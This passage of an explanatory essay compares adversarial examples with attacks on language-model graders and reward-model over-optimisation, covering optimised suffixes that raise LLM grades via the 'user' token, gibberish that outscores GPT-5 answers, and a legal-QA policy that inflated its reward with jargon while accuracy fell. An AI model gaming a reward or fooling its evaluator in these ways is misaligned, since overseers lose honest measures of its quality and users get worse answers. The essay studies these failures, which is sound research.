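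These experiments don't test whether small changes add up, because Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbations. A proportional law is also roughly what we would expect from many systems, since a set of equations can usually satisfy about as many conditions as it has free variables. The experiments show how much control is available somewhere in the space of activations, but not how close to ordinary text that control begins. Fort leaves size-limited attacks to future work.

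### Unreadable strings

Most attackers can only type text, but some strings that look like nonsense have precise effects. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) gives examples for LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna, two open chat models. One jumble of word fragments made Vicuna produce a target sentence about a footballer, word for word. But the strings are not entirely meaningless. One that produced a sentence about a genus of worms contained the words "genus" and "family", so ordinary word associations may partly explain their effects.

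Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, traced such an effect to its cause. They had Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, grade essays by high-school students. A linear function of the activations halfway through the network predicted the model's grade before it wrote any analysis of the essay, with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. The direction that represented the top grade was similar across essay topics and instructions. Yamamura and Ganguli then searched for short suffixes that moved the activations in this direction.

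The suffixes raised grades on topics and instructions not used in the search. One of them also worked on other models, including Google's Gemini 1.5, though it tended to have less effect on larger ones and sometimes lowered the grades of weak essays.

So far this resembles an attack on an image classifier, since the suffixes push along one internal direction and also work on other models. But the three most effective suffixes all had the word "user" near the beginning, and they lost much of their effect without it. Chat models are trained on conversations in which this word marks the user's turn. Yamamura and Ganguli suggest that the graders therefore processed the rest of the suffix as a request from the user. That text consisted largely of words used to ask for praise, and replacing them with their opposites lowered the grades.

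To test this, they fine-tuned the underlying Llama model twice, once with the usual format and once with a new marker that appears nowhere else in text. The suffixes affected the second model far less. They did not search for new suffixes, which might still work on it. Even so, this failure came from a few words with identifiable functions rather than from thousands of tiny contributions. Many chat models use similar formats, which explains why the suffixes transfer between them.

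### Images in multimodal models

Models that accept images lose the protection of a fixed vocabulary. Fort points out that Flamingo, an early model of this kind, places vectors computed from an image among the vectors for the text. An attacker who controls the image can again make thousands of small continuous changes, but has less freedom than in Fort's experiments because the image must pass through an encoder, which can produce only some of the possible vectors.

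The encoders themselves are easy to fool. Salvatore and colleagues report that CLIP gives a photograph of a cat a similarity of about 0.3 to a short description such as "an image of a cat", and gives plain static about 0.25. When they searched for noise images that CLIP would match confidently, the results scored at least 0.6, about twice the photograph's score. That search set no fixed limit on the size of the changes, but the work on geometric detectors showed that attacks limited to 8/255 also move the embeddings of vision-language models.

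### Optimising against a learned score

Training can push a language model towards unfamiliar outputs even without an attacker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

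The learned score is only a proxy for what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in the proxy score as a sign of over-optimisation if independently measured performance falls at the same time. The difference between the two is meaningful only if both use the same scale, and part of it may exist before any optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language model outputs against the smaller models' scores, and tracked both those scores and the gold reward.

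They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses in units called nats how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats and the best of 60,000 about 10. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

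best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it is lost. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. More training data for the reward model reduced the gap between proxy and gold reward, while a larger policy left it almost unchanged.

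### Many weak errors and one large change

Over-optimisation resembles an adversarial attack, as a linear example shows. Suppose answers vary in many independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is w·x. Shifting the average features by δ produces a divergence of ‖δ‖²/2, so limiting the divergence to K nats limits the L2 norm of the shift to √(2K). Within that limit, the shift that raises the score most points along w and raises it by √(2K)·‖w‖. This matches the growth of the proxy score with the square root of the divergence.

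Now suppose that one feature is the answer's true quality, with a weight of 1, and that 1,000 others are unrelated to quality but were mistakenly given weights of 0.05 each. In an ordinary answer these errors mostly cancel, leaving a net error of about 1.6 in either direction. With a budget of 5 nats, the best shift raises the average score by 5.9. It moves each irrelevant feature by only 0.08 standard deviations, but together these features supply 4.2 of the increase, while quality supplies the other 1.7.

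But the total change is much larger than in an adversarial example. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran reinforcement learning until the KL divergence from the original policy exceeded 200 nats. In the linear example, 200 nats is a shift of 20 standard deviations, which the original policy would practically never produce by chance. An over-optimised answer can also be a different text from the original answer, so its true quality can change along with its score, whereas the correct label of an attacked picture stays the same.

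The linear example also doesn't explain why quality falls, because quality in the example keeps rising at 29% of the rate of the score, however far the optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues derived the same result for a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and concluded that their declining curves must have another cause. Extrapolation is a likely one. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Wolf and colleagues observe that an optimised policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, which is the closest counterpart to leaving the data manifold.

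### Measurements since 2022

Wolf and colleagues tested whether collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model would fix this failure. This resembles adversarial training, because the reward model learns the correct judgement on the outputs that misled it. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge answers in place of people.

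In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive and was closer to the proxy reward. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised state did not fully recover. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every variant.

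How far a policy can safely go depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a divergence of K nats is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the limit from the linear example. The second means that optimising much beyond ln(pM) nats cannot bring any further benefit. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

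They tested the dependence on M using reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. The highest gold reward achievable with each reward model grew roughly as √(ln M), which explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest reward models, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

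Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning describes these methods well too. The analogy with adversarial examples is looser here, because there is no fixed model whose errors the search can exploit.

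The drift can also produce text that looks normal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

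Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had already dropped from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, out of 476. The logged divergence was still below 0.01, but the total change could still have been large. Training software often logs an average per token, and the divergence over a whole answer would then be hundreds of times greater. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour greatly, so divergence is a poor guide when comparing different methods.

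### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst case by using reinforcement learning to find unreadable strings that two reward models scored highly. One of the models had ranked first on a public benchmark. They ran two versions of the search and compared the resulting strings with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and with random tokens.

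| Answers | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | +33.6 | +16.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | +43.8 | +14.8 |

Random tokens are as unlike normal answers as the optimised strings are, but they score badly. Being far from the training data is therefore not enough to fool a reward model, just as leaving the manifold with static is not enough to fool an image classifier like CLIP.

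It is less clear that the high scores come from many small contributions. Zhang and colleagues truncated the strings from the first version at different lengths and scored them with the Llama-based model. If each token added a little, the score should have grown steadily with length. Instead it stayed at about +7 or below for the first 1,792 tokens and jumped to over +30 at the full 2,048. A linear sum over tokens can't produce such a jump unless the last tokens have nearly all the weight.

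Zhang and colleagues also made such strings easier to find than they would be in ordinary training. They scrambled the policy's tokens so that its output could not be normal language, and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. Their results show that a search can find these strings, but ordinary RLHF is much more likely to end in something like the padded legal answers.

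### Failures on ordinary text

Many faults of reward models appear on fluent, familiar answers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward models preferred long answers regardless of quality, and flattering or persuasive answers over correct ones. A careful reader might make the same mistakes, and such preferences can come from the human comparisons themselves. In that case, the reward model has learned its training data accurately, and the error can be explained without geometry. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, length is a useful but non-robust feature because it predicts people's choices in normal data but a policy can easily inflate it. Unlike the faint patterns in images, though, length is easy for people to notice.

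Over-optimisation can also involve the opposite of an adversarial example. An attacked image classifier changes its output in response to something that should not matter, whereas an evaluator may give the same score when something important changes, such as whether a legal conclusion is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that optimisation forces a policy into the evaluator's "null space", the changes that do not affect its score. Both faults can occur together, when a policy gains points for style and loses accuracy that the score does not measure.

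Language models in general also have failures that off-manifold sensitivity doesn't explain. A model that answers a simple question falsely, agrees with a user's mistake or carries out a harmful request in plain English is responding to text much like its training data. These failures more likely come from what the training data contained and what the training rewarded.

### A small case of alignment or a narrow fault

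Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment", meaning a gap between what people and machines perceive. They argue that if researchers have not closed this gap for pictures in over a decade, making AI systems behave as people intend across all possible text and images may be even harder.

The evidence from reward models supports part of this view. Like image classifiers, reward models are reliable on the inputs they normally receive and unreliable on inputs that a search has selected for the scores they produce. High benchmark accuracy does little to predict this failure, and more data reduces it only slowly. The image problem is easier in one respect, because a defender who changes a photograph slightly already knows the correct label. Adversarial training can therefore produce millions of correctly labelled images without further human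 judgement. A policy's new answers have no known label, so someone has to judge each one, and answers to legal questions need a lawyer to judge them.

Yamamura and Ganguli's result supports the narrower view, at least for the strings they studied. They found a specific cause and greatly weakened it by changing one token in the training format. Other strings may have equally specific causes, so what looks like a deep property of high-dimensional models could be a collection of separate faults, but nobody has traced enough strings to know.

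A reward model may be useful even if it is not robust to optimised inputs. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose before it fell, so a developer who stops early enough keeps a real improvement. It is hard to know when to stop without a gold reward, however. Robustness would not guarantee a useful reward model either. A reward model that no search could exploit would still reproduce any mistakes in the human judgements it learned from, and a system can recognise what people want without being trained to act on it. The comparison with adversarial examples is therefore most useful where a strong search runs against a fixed learned score, and it is of little use for understanding how a model behaves on everyday requests.
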